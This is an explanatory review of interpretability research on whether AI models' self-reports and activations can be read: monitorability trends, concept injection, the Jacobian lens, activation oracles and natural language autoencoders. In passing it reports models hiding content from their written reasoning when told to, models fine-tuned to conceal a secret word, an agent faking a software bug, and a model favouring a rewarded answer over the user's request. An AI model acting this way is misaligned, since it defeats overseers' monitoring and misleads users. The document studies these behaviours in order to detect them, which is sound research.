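The reasoning a model writes before it answers is a more promising source of a true account than an explanation it gives afterward, because the model can use what it has written to reach the answer. But models depend on this written reasoning less and less. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster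 than they had anticipated.

One test used maths problems that the models had to solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技. The limit for models that AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving certain content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. The tests show that a model can now work through a long chain of steps that don't appear in its text, but they don't show how often models leave content out of their reasoning without being told to.

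### Noticing an injected concept

Concept injection directly tests whether an internal state can cause a report. In 2025, Lindsey added the activation pattern for a concept to a model's residual stream and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The text was the same with and without the injection, so the model could not have got the answer from the text. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported an injected thought when there was none.

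At these rates, a "yes" is good evidence of an injection, but a "no" is almost no evidence against one. If half of 100 trials contain an injection, the model answers "yes" in 10 and "no" in 90, and 40 of the "no" answers are wrong.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a variant of this test on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started the model's reply with a claim that it had detected an injected thought. Without any injection, the most likely next word was "elephant". That word was also prominent in the model's activations while it was still reading the question, so the answer may have described something real, though it looks like confabulation. When they injected "lightning" during the question, the model named lightning instead, and the same worked for most concepts they tried. The injection didn't make the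 model say "lightning" earlier in the reply, which counts against the simplest objection, that injection just makes a word more likely everywhere. However, because the reply already claimed a detection, this variant tests whether the model can name a concept, not whether it can detect one.

Stricter controls have undermined other positive results. Eftekharizadeh reports that Singh and colleagues showed that earlier evidence of introspection failed when tested against input-only baselines and controls with changed labels. A model isn't introspecting if an outsider can infer its state from the prompt at least as well as the model can report it.

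Training may also make models better at explaining their own computation. In 2025, Li, Guo and colleagues trained language models to describe what their features represent, what happens when researchers change their activations, and which words in a prompt affect the output. A model generally explained itself better than another model did, even when the other model was more capable, which suggests some privileged access to its own internals. But a model trained on the results of interpretability experiments can be no more reliable than those experiments, and describing its features well in general is different from reporting what caused a particular answer.

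### A lens for what the model is ready to say

To find out which internal states a model can report, Gurnee and colleagues developed the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of slopes that gives the effect of a tiny change in each input of a function on each of its outputs. Here the input is the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and the output is the residual stream in the final layer at the same position or a later one, $t'$. The lens averages these tables over positions and a thousand prompts, and then applies the unembedding $W_U$:

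$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The result is a ranked list of the words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. Averaging over many prompts helps separate a concept from its use in any one prompt. In a question about capitals, a "France" direction might mainly raise the score for "Paris", but over many prompts its most consistent effect should be on "France".

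Each word in the vocabulary now has its own direction at each layer. The J-space is the set of activations that combine a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. Gurnee and colleagues then edit a concept by swapping its coordinate with another concept's. If an activation contains 3 units of "spider", 0.5 units of "ant" and some remainder, the edited version has 0.5 units of "spider", 3 units of "ant" and the same remainder. When the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this edit changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6, although the prompt names neither animal.

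The lens finds directions that make the model say certain words, so we would expect editing them to change what the model says. To test concepts without relying on the lens, Gurnee and colleagues also derived a vector for each concept from the activations after "Tell me about" and the concept's name. They split this vector into a part inside the J-space, which had only 6 to 7% of its variance, and a part outside. Then they asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it, and they swapped in a different item.

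| What they swapped | New item among the five likeliest answers |
|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 88% |
| The part of the concept vector inside the J-space | 59% |
| The part outside, scaled to the same size | 5% |

Also stopping the concept from re-entering the J-space reduced the 5% to zero. This is strong evidence that reports depend on a small part of what the model represents, but the split still favours the part most closely tied to words. The reasoning experiments are less open to that objection. On 90 questions with an unstated intermediate step, swapping the J-space part of the intermediate concept produced the matching new answer 61% of the time. Swapping the rest did so 28% of the time, or 6% with the J-space held fixed. The model never had to name the intermediate concept, so the J-space directions do more than prepare it to speak.

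### What lies outside the reportable part

The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations at any layer, and readable content appears in it only from about a third of the way through the network. Variance doesn't measure importance, so this doesn't mean that 90% of the computation is inaccessible to the model. Removing the J-space and testing what the model can still do is more informative.

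Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage. Performance on multi-step reasoning fell to near zero under the heaviest ablation, and performance on summarising, translating and writing sonnets fell below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

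Another experiment shows how this could mislead someone who asks the model about itself. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space.

| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
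| Say whether another language intrudes (a French sentence does) | Yes | Yes |

After the swap, the model would call the passage French and go on writing Spanish. Its report would match the internal state that its reports are based on, but would be wrong about the information that guided its writing. No one edits deployed models this way, so the experiment shows only that the two can differ. How often they differ in ordinary use is unknown.

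Asking a model about its computation can also change that computation. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with regular line breaks, it tracked the line length, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When asked for the length, it answered correctly, and number words appeared in the J-space at many positions in the same text. The question had put information the model was already using into a form it could report. A true answer in a conversation may therefore describe a computation that the question caused.

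This suggests that a person can usefully ask a model about an intermediate result in deliberate reasoning, such as which animal it had in mind, because the answer has a reasonable chance of coming from the state it describes. Asking how the model recognised the language or kept the sentence grammatical is less useful. That processing mostly bypasses the J-space, so the answer most likely comes from training text about language models or people.

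Training a model to talk about its conduct can also change how it behaves. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles when someone interrupted a task to ask, and then tested it without interruptions. In summaries of work where an agent had faked a software bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Ablating the lens directions for ethical words raised the score to 0.22. The training effect is useful if the aim is better behaviour, but a developer who trains a model to explain itself can't assume that the computation being explained will stay the same.

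### Where the commentators disagree

Anthropic invited outside experts to respond to the study and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The study's title refers to a neuroscience theory that information becomes reportable once it enters a shared workspace that many specialised processes can read. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists behind the theory, see many parallels between this workspace and the J-space. They also warn that people's insight into their own thinking is largely limited to slow, step-by-step thought, and that people often invent explanations for the rest. They suspect that models have the same weakness, but concede that the evidence is still thin.

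Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long accept that some representations are privileged, but question whether these form a single workspace. Some may be available for arithmetic and others for creative writing, through separate mechanisms, and the lens may group them together only because they all affect later words. This would matter considerably for self-reports, though Butlin and colleagues don't discuss it. Success in reporting one kind of content would be some evidence about other kinds if there were a single workspace, but otherwise researchers would have to test each kind separately. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) points to the unusually dense wiring of the J-space. In places, about a hundred times as many components read from and write to it as do so for ordinary patterns. Butlin and colleagues reply that one would expect a method that looks for influential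 directions to find well-connected ones.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, tried to replicate the study on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Swapping concepts had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. He reproduced the multilingual results but not the poetry and arithmetic results, though this may be due to mistakes in the replication or to the weaker model. On questions with an intermediate step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate, so this test couldn't show that the model reasons in steps. Nanda still finds the central claim convincing, and expects the lens to be useful for generating hypotheses but to produce many false positives.

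Nanda also points out that the lens finds the variables a model uses but shows little about how the model computes them. The alignments in Alpaca had the same limit. An honest report of the J-space would therefore list "spider" and then "eight", but not the steps between them.

### What would show that an explanation used the real cause

Eftekharizadeh argues that the usual evidence isn't enough to show that a model's explanation draws on the real cause of its answer. Researchers might, for example, find the hint about the expert's opinion somewhere in the computation that produces the explanation. Eftekharizadeh pairs each kind of evidence with a control that could refute the claim.

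| Apparent evidence | Other possible reason | Refuting result |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the hint's effect on the explanation | They matter for any fluent text | Similar components, equally important in general, carry as much |
| Patching activations from the answer into the explanation changes the explanation | Any foreign activation would change it | Activations from a run with a different hint change it just as much |
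| A direction in the activations reveals which option the hint named | The explanation doesn't use that direction | A direction fitted to scrambled labels has the same effect |

The patching test shows why the controls matter. Patching in activations from the run with the original hint moved the explanation's output by 0.194, but activations from a run with a different hint moved it by 0.189, so almost all of the effect came from the patching itself.

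For the third kind of evidence, the proposal fixes a threshold in advance. If $\theta$ is the effect of editing the hint's direction and $\theta_0$ the effect of editing the control direction, then

$$R = \frac{|\theta_0|}{|\theta|}$$

is the share of the effect that needs no information about the hint. The upper end of its 95% confidence interval must be below 0.5. In addition, the hint's own effect must be clearly different from zero, and the control's must be close to zero on a scale where 1 is the effect of actually changing the hint.

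In Llama-3.2-3B, the direction recovered the hint with an $R^2$ of 0.955, and erasing it had an effect of 0.0028. A random direction with similar statistical properties had a clearly smaller effect, so a study with only that control would have reported a success. But the direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, so the claim failed. Neither Qwen model passed. Llama-3.2-1B passed on one of the two types of edit, but for that type the edits along the hint's direction were about three to twelve times as large as those along the control directions, which could explain the difference in effect.

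A failure means only that researchers haven't established the claim. These tests could easily have missed a real influence, because the researchers edited only one direction at one position, in an early layer chosen for how well it encodes the hint. The sentence about the expert also stayed in the prompt, where the model could draw on it directly when writing its explanation. Changing the hint also changed whether the expert agreed with the model's answer, so even a pass wouldn't have shown whether the hint or the agreement mattered.

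The workspace experiments already meet part of this standard. When researchers swap "spider" for "ant", the model gives the number of legs on an ant, and when they swap "soccer" for "rugby", it answers "rugby", so the effect depends on which concept they insert. But these experiments concern what is in a model's activations while it answers, and the question "Why did you choose that?" is about an answer the model has already given. The decisive test for that question would be to change the cause of the answer inside the model, keep the answer and the text the same, and see whether the explanation changes.

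## Can a model's activations be put into words?

An activation verbalizer is a language model that describes another model's activations, or answers questions about them, in words. The model under study processes a text as usual and isn't asked to explain itself, so the result depends on the verbalizer rather than on the studied model's ability or willingness to give a true account. But the verbalizer is also a language model, and it will also write something fluent when it has little information.

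### Asking questions about an activation

A language model takes token embeddings as input, and activations from its middle layers look quite different, so it can't reliably interpret them without training. LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt proposed in 2024, trains a copy of the model, the verbalizer, to interpret them. Barez and colleagues describe its training data as triplets of an activation, a question and an answer. The activation comes from a run on a control prompt that gives the model a known attribute, for example by telling it to be formal and professional. The verbalizer has to answer "What is the assistant's tone?" from the activations alone.

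Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers on a broader mix of tasks. Their oracle's prompt names the layer that the activations come from, followed by one placeholder token for each activation and then the question, as in "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" If $h_i$ is the oracle's own activation at the $i$th placeholder, just after its second layer, and $v_i$ is the activation from the model under study, the oracle continues with

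$$h'_i = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The formula uses the direction of $v_i$ but not its length. If $h_i = (3, 4)$ and $v_i = (0, 20)$, it shrinks $v_i$ to $(0, 5)$, which has the same length as $h_i$, and adds it to $h_i$ to give $(3, 9)$.

The training set had about a million examples. Some were LatentQA questions about a model's instructions, and others were yes/no questions that Karvonen and colleagues made from seven classification datasets. The rest asked the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations.

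The most interesting tests concern information that never appears in the text. Other researchers had fine-tuned 20 copies of Google's Gemma-2-9B to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. An oracle trained only on activations from the original model named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used a model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the biographies of 100 invented people, showed them only a name, and asked the oracle for details such as the person's favourite food. It was right about 14% of the time in three open models and 35% in Claude Haiku 3.5, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy of the open models. These oracles are often wrong, but they seem to recover some information that isn't in the text.

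### Recovering the text instead of reading the state

Activations contain a lot of information about the text that produced them, so an oracle could reconstruct the text and answer from that. Researchers call this text inversion. Suppose a model has been fine-tuned to believe that the capital of France is Lyon. An oracle given the model's activations on "The capital of France is" and asked which city comes next might recover the sentence and answer "Paris" from its own knowledge. On an ordinary model, the same procedure would give the right answer, and the oracle would appear to have read the model's belief from its activations.

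In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues showed that common tests can't rule this out. On six kinds of factual question, such as which currency a country uses, a LatentQA verbalizer for Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64% accuracy, and so did an ordinary copy of Llama that saw only the text. Li and colleagues then trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations. Answers based on these reconstructions were about as accurate as the verbalizer's on most of the questions.

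They also invented people whose tastes and nationalities fitted their names, then shuffled these details and fine-tuned a model on the result. When the verbalizer read this model's activations, its answers matched the original details better than the shuffled ones the model had learned, so it was apparently inferring them from the names. When the names and attributes were entirely made up, none of its answers were correct.

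Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, tested the released oracles for Alibaba's Qwen3 models on three tasks where text inversion can't help. The oracles performed at or near chance on all three. An earlier version of the study, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, gives the details. In one task, the model received a problem that was either complete or missing a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. The oracle saw activations from words that appeared in the model's reasoning for both versions, such as "That means we only need to". It gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing fact. When asked to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, it kept suggesting 10 and 12, even when the answer was −8369.

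An oracle can also answer from its own knowledge instead of the activations. Jakkli and colleagues asked about subjects on which Chinese models withhold information, and on some topics the oracle revealed more when it received no activations. An oracle's answer is therefore hard to interpret without a control run that leaves the activations out. The oracles were better at noticing small artificial changes to the activations. When researchers steered a model towards talking like a pirate, the oracles detected the steering before its effect was visible in the model's text.

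### Better questions and calibrated answers

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) attributes some of these failures to the LatentQA questions. The activations may not contain the answers, so training can encourage the oracle to guess. To replace these questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a model's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part that is hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle has to answer it from the activations of the first part. On the paper's benchmark, where 0 is chance, this change raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310. Adding several neighbouring layers, more text written by the model itself and a stronger injection raised it to 0.435. The paper still describes the gains in capability as marginal and warns that the oracles often make things up.

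It would help to know when an activation oracle's answer is wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares five measures of confidence on the secret-word task. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The separation score is how often a right answer had higher confidence than the wrong answer it was paired with, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The ranges cover four oracles.

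| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability among the 20 possible words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

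The oracle's stated confidence is not a useful guide to whether its answer is right. In two samples from a model that was hiding the word "blue", the oracle stated 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one. Measuring confidence by agreement among repeated answers gave 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. Having the oracle choose from a list works best, partly because it rules out answers like "secret" or "password", but someone looking for an unknown hidden goal has no such list.

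Bauer and colleagues raised the accuracy of free-form answers on the secret-word task from 46.6% to 94.3% by keeping only answers that at least eight of ten samples shared, though this left just 19.4% of the cases. They also found that an oracle could score 50% on yes/no questions because its output was nearly always "No", even though its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" separated the cases quite well (0.83). Some of the negative results may therefore underestimate what the oracles can detect.

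An oracle's failure to mention a concept is harder to interpret than a confident answer, which can at least be checked. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) shows that a fine-tuned oracle can have blind spots for particular concepts, so an omission doesn't show that the activations lack the concept.

### Explanations that have to rebuild the activation

An oracle answers only the questions someone thinks to ask, and training it requires activations whose contents researchers already know. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids both restrictions with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns an activation into text and the text back into an activation. If the reconstructed activation is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the original's information.

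The verbalizer is a copy of the model under study. The researchers prompt it to describe a vector, and they replace the embedding of a special token in the prompt with the activation. The verbalizer then generates a description of four or five short passages. The reconstructor is another copy of the model, cut off after the layer the activation came from. It processes the description, and a learned linear map (plus a constant) converts the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

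Without preparation, the verbalizer writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would need to be "thinking about" there to predict what came next. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. After this warm start, reinforcement learning takes over. For each activation $h$, the verbalizer $V$ writes a description $z$, and the reconstructor $R$ turns it into $R(z)$. Both try to reduce the loss

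$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)} \lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. For the verbalizer, the negative squared error serves as a reward, so descriptions that lead to better reconstructions become more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the style of the warm start helps to keep the text readable. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

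$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h} \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives a squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructions have an error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. It was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6 to 0.8 with reinforcement learning, in Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

The verbalizer and the reconstructor could have developed a private code. In early runs without the warm start, the text sometimes became garbled while the FVE kept rising. In the final versions, paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in their ordinary meaning.

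Text inversion is also possible here, and the descriptions sometimes quote the source. They can't reproduce all of it, because they have fewer than 500 tokens and the source texts are longer. They can also contain information that isn't in the source. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing NLAs to twelve models that were hiding a word, and the word appeared in the descriptions at 14 to 27% of positions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) recovered the word for most such models by verbalizing the difference between their activations and those of the original model.

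### Why the model answered in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. In one case, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five conversations, each involving a different foreign language, the descriptions mentioned that language long before the model used it and rarely mentioned any other foreign language.

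This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that the training data contained foreign-language prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the responses. A model trained on such data would learn to look for faint signs of the user's "real" language. They searched the data and found examples of this.

The discovery is good evidence for the diagnosis because it doesn't rely on the NLA. The diagnosis would have been hard to make with an oracle, because someone would first have had to think of asking whether the model believed the user was Russian, and the question might have suggested the answer. The NLA was useful here because one theme kept recurring in its output, though the individual sentences may not have been accurate.

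### Useful descriptions full of false claims

Individual sentences in the descriptions are often false. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. One language model used only the descriptions to answer questions about the source text, such as its topic or tense. Another split the descriptions into claims and checked them against the source.

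| Model under study | Accuracy on questions about the source | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

Both columns can be right because the descriptions tend to get the theme right and the details wrong. In one source text, Jonn Hart was the stage name of a man named Di'Jonn Grizzell. A reader could tell from the description that the passage was about someone's real name, but the three names it gave, including Kristopher Ellis, were invented. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that claims about themes were more reliable than specific ones, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens.

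Training can leave false details in a description because they can improve the reconstruction. Suppose a passage about a Korean dynasty produces the activation (0.8, 0.6), and the reconstructor turns "a historical text" into (1, 0) and "a text about King Jungjong" into (0.6, 0.8). The squared errors are 0.40 and 0.08. The second description gets the higher reward even if the passage never mentions Jungjong, because naming a Korean king moves the reconstruction towards Korean history.

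A true detail should usually help reconstruction even more than a false one. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from descriptions, removing true ones damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, though the effect was noisy. Even so, false claims stayed about as common during training in the Claude models, and they became more common when Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models. Lek and colleagues also cite work by Zhang and Turner in which NLAs with different starting points reconstructed activations about equally well, although some gave more plausible descriptions than others. Evidently, the text can vary a lot without making reconstruction much worse.

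### Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues identify another weakness of the reward. The reconstructor must output a single guess, so its best possible score depends only on the average of the activations that fit a description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, always with length one. If the reconstructor guesses "right", the squared errors for the four cases are 0, 4, 2 and 2, which average 2. If the verbalizer then adds that the direction is horizontal, only the cases with errors 0 and 4 remain. Their average is still 2, so the reward does not increase even though the added statement is true and informative.

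Flow-NLA, their alternative, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and asks it to work out the noise. A noisy copy of "right" might lie halfway between right and up. Without the description, the best estimate is a compromise between the two. The word "horizontal" excludes "up" and makes the estimate more accurate. The reward is

$$R(h, z) = -\frac{1}{2} \int_{-8}^{8} \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon} \lVert \epsilon - \hat{\epsilon}(x_\lambda, \lambda, z) \rVert^2 \, d\lambda$$

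where $x_\lambda$ is the noisy activation, $\epsilon$ the noise, $\hat{\epsilon}$ the reconstructor's estimate of it, and $\lambda$ runs from mostly noise to mostly signal.

| Model under study | Accuracy, ordinary NLA | Accuracy, Flow-NLA | False or unsupported claims, ordinary NLA | False or unsupported claims, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.7% | 80.3% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2% | 83.8% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
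| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 77.5% | 78.4% | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA makes fewer false or unsupported claims than the ordinary NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained themselves, without losing useful information, but most of its claims still fail the check. The argument about horizontal directions explains why the new reward is sensitive to more information, but not why the verbalizer would fabricate less, since the reward still never compares the text with the source.

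### What an activation contains and what it does

A description can match the source text perfectly and still be false of the model's computation, because the source is the model's input and the model may ignore the part described. Checking against the source can also reject true claims. If a model is planning a rhyme that it hasn't written yet, the text so far won't support a description that names the rhyme. Some of the unsupported claims that Lek and colleagues counted may be true in this way, though invented names clearly aren't.

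Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make a similar objection to reconstruction. They imagine a description that says a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first half to find the right activation. If so, removing the second half wouldn't change the score, and a false account of the state's purpose would score just as well if its wording led the reconstructor to the same activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' deletion test doesn't answer this objection, because they deleted only claims about the input text.

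Interventions can narrow the gap. In one experiment, the instructions to Claude Opus 4.6 indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the NLA's description at one token and had the reconstructor convert both versions into activations. Adding the difference to the model's activation at that token made odd answers much more common than adding a random vector did, so the edited direction affects the choice. As Šekrst and Geld point out, the state could still be a belief about the reward, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain kind of answer, because all three could respond to the edit in the same way.

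Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating the descriptions as hypotheses and testing them by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that the most important cases are the hardest to test. Researchers can search the training data to check a hypothesis about Russian replies, but there may be no comparable record of a model's hidden goal.

An NLA also describes one layer at a time and doesn't show how the model arrived at an activation or which later components use it. On the Dallas prompt, even if a description of an activation at the last word correctly mentioned Texas, we wouldn't know whether the model had derived Texas from "Dallas", or whether "Austin" depended on Texas or came from the shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues needed an attribution graph and an intervention to find out.

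## What do the approaches say about the same computation?

Researchers have used several of the approaches to study how a model adds two numbers and how it plans a rhyme, each of which it could do in more than one way.

### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95. It described the method most people learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add 1, 3 and 5 to get 9. But the attribution graph for its answer contained two parallel paths and no carrying.

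One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 57 lead to a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other path deals only with the last digits. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a feature for this combination, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The first path can be quite imprecise, because any estimate between 90 and 100 would have given the same answer.

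The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. The model needs this step because a feature that adds up its inputs and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold can't recognise a sum directly. If it were active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it would also have to be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, since both pairs of sums contain the same four numbers.

The same feature was active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year, 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature supplies the last digit even when the prompt isn't a written sum like "36+59=".

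Lindsey and colleagues also traced the answer in the conversation where Claude explained itself, and found the same features as for the sum alone. The graph misses parts of the computation, and these could include a carry, but Claude's account would still be wrong because it leaves out the estimate. The researchers suggest that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process.

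### A collection of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied the neurons that four open models use for arithmetic. In Llama 3 8B, they used activation patching to find a circuit of MLP blocks and a few attention heads. The circuit had a normalised faithfulness of 0.96, with average activations as the baseline. In the second half of the model, keeping about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) was enough for high faithfulness.

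They then plotted each important neuron's activation for different pairs of numbers. One neuron was active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to simple properties, such as the first number being even. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one rule of this kind.

Such rules could add 36 and 59 if some neurons raised the scores of all numbers from 90 to 99, others raised the scores of multiples of 5, and others raised the scores of odd numbers. Only 95 would get all three increases. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules work side by side in no particular order.

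Knocking out all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on the sums that fit the rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy fell less on other sums. The remaining rules evidently make up for much of the loss, and some neurons also fail to respond to sums that fit their rule. When the model got a sum wrong, the relevant neurons together raised the score of the right answer slightly less than usual, though there were no fewer of them.

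### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that the activations for a number $a$ fit the formula

$$\mathrm{helix}(a) = C\,\Big[a,\; \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\; \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\Big]_{T = 2,\,5,\,10,\,100}$$

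where $C$ is a matrix fitted to the activations. The bracket contains nine numbers, one that grows steadily with $a$ and two for each of the four periods $T$. Each period works like a dial that goes round once every $T$ numbers. To add two numbers, the model would add their angles on every dial. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, after the method that other researchers had found in small transformers trained on modular addition.

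| Dial | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Combined angle | What it says about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| Period 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| Period 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| Period 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

No step involves carrying. The last dial would be enough if the model could read it perfectly, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, compared with 36° on the dial for the last digit, so the other dials protect against small errors.

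To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum, then replaced that number's activation with the helix fit for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the original answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the complete original activation. Using only the nine directions in which the activations vary most raised it by 6.13, and using a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that it can fit any data.

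In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the two helices to the last position. MLP blocks 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and blocks 19 to 27 turn that into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate how the blocks combine the helices. They suggest that the model uses identities such as

$$\cos(x + y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

On the dial for the last digit, this gives (−0.81)(0.81) − (−0.59)(−0.59) ≈ −1, which is the cosine of 180° and corresponds to a final 5. That is the correct digit, but nobody has found these multiplications in the model.

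### Are these accounts compatible?

The three accounts are largely compatible. The helix describes how the model represents numbers, and the heuristics describe what individual neurons do with them. For example, a neuron that responds to odd sums follows a heuristic in one description and a wave of period 2 in the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted such waves to the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons, and replacing the inputs with the fitted waves preserved about 75% of the performance. Claude's two paths also resemble a coarse reading of the number's size and a precise reading of its last digit.

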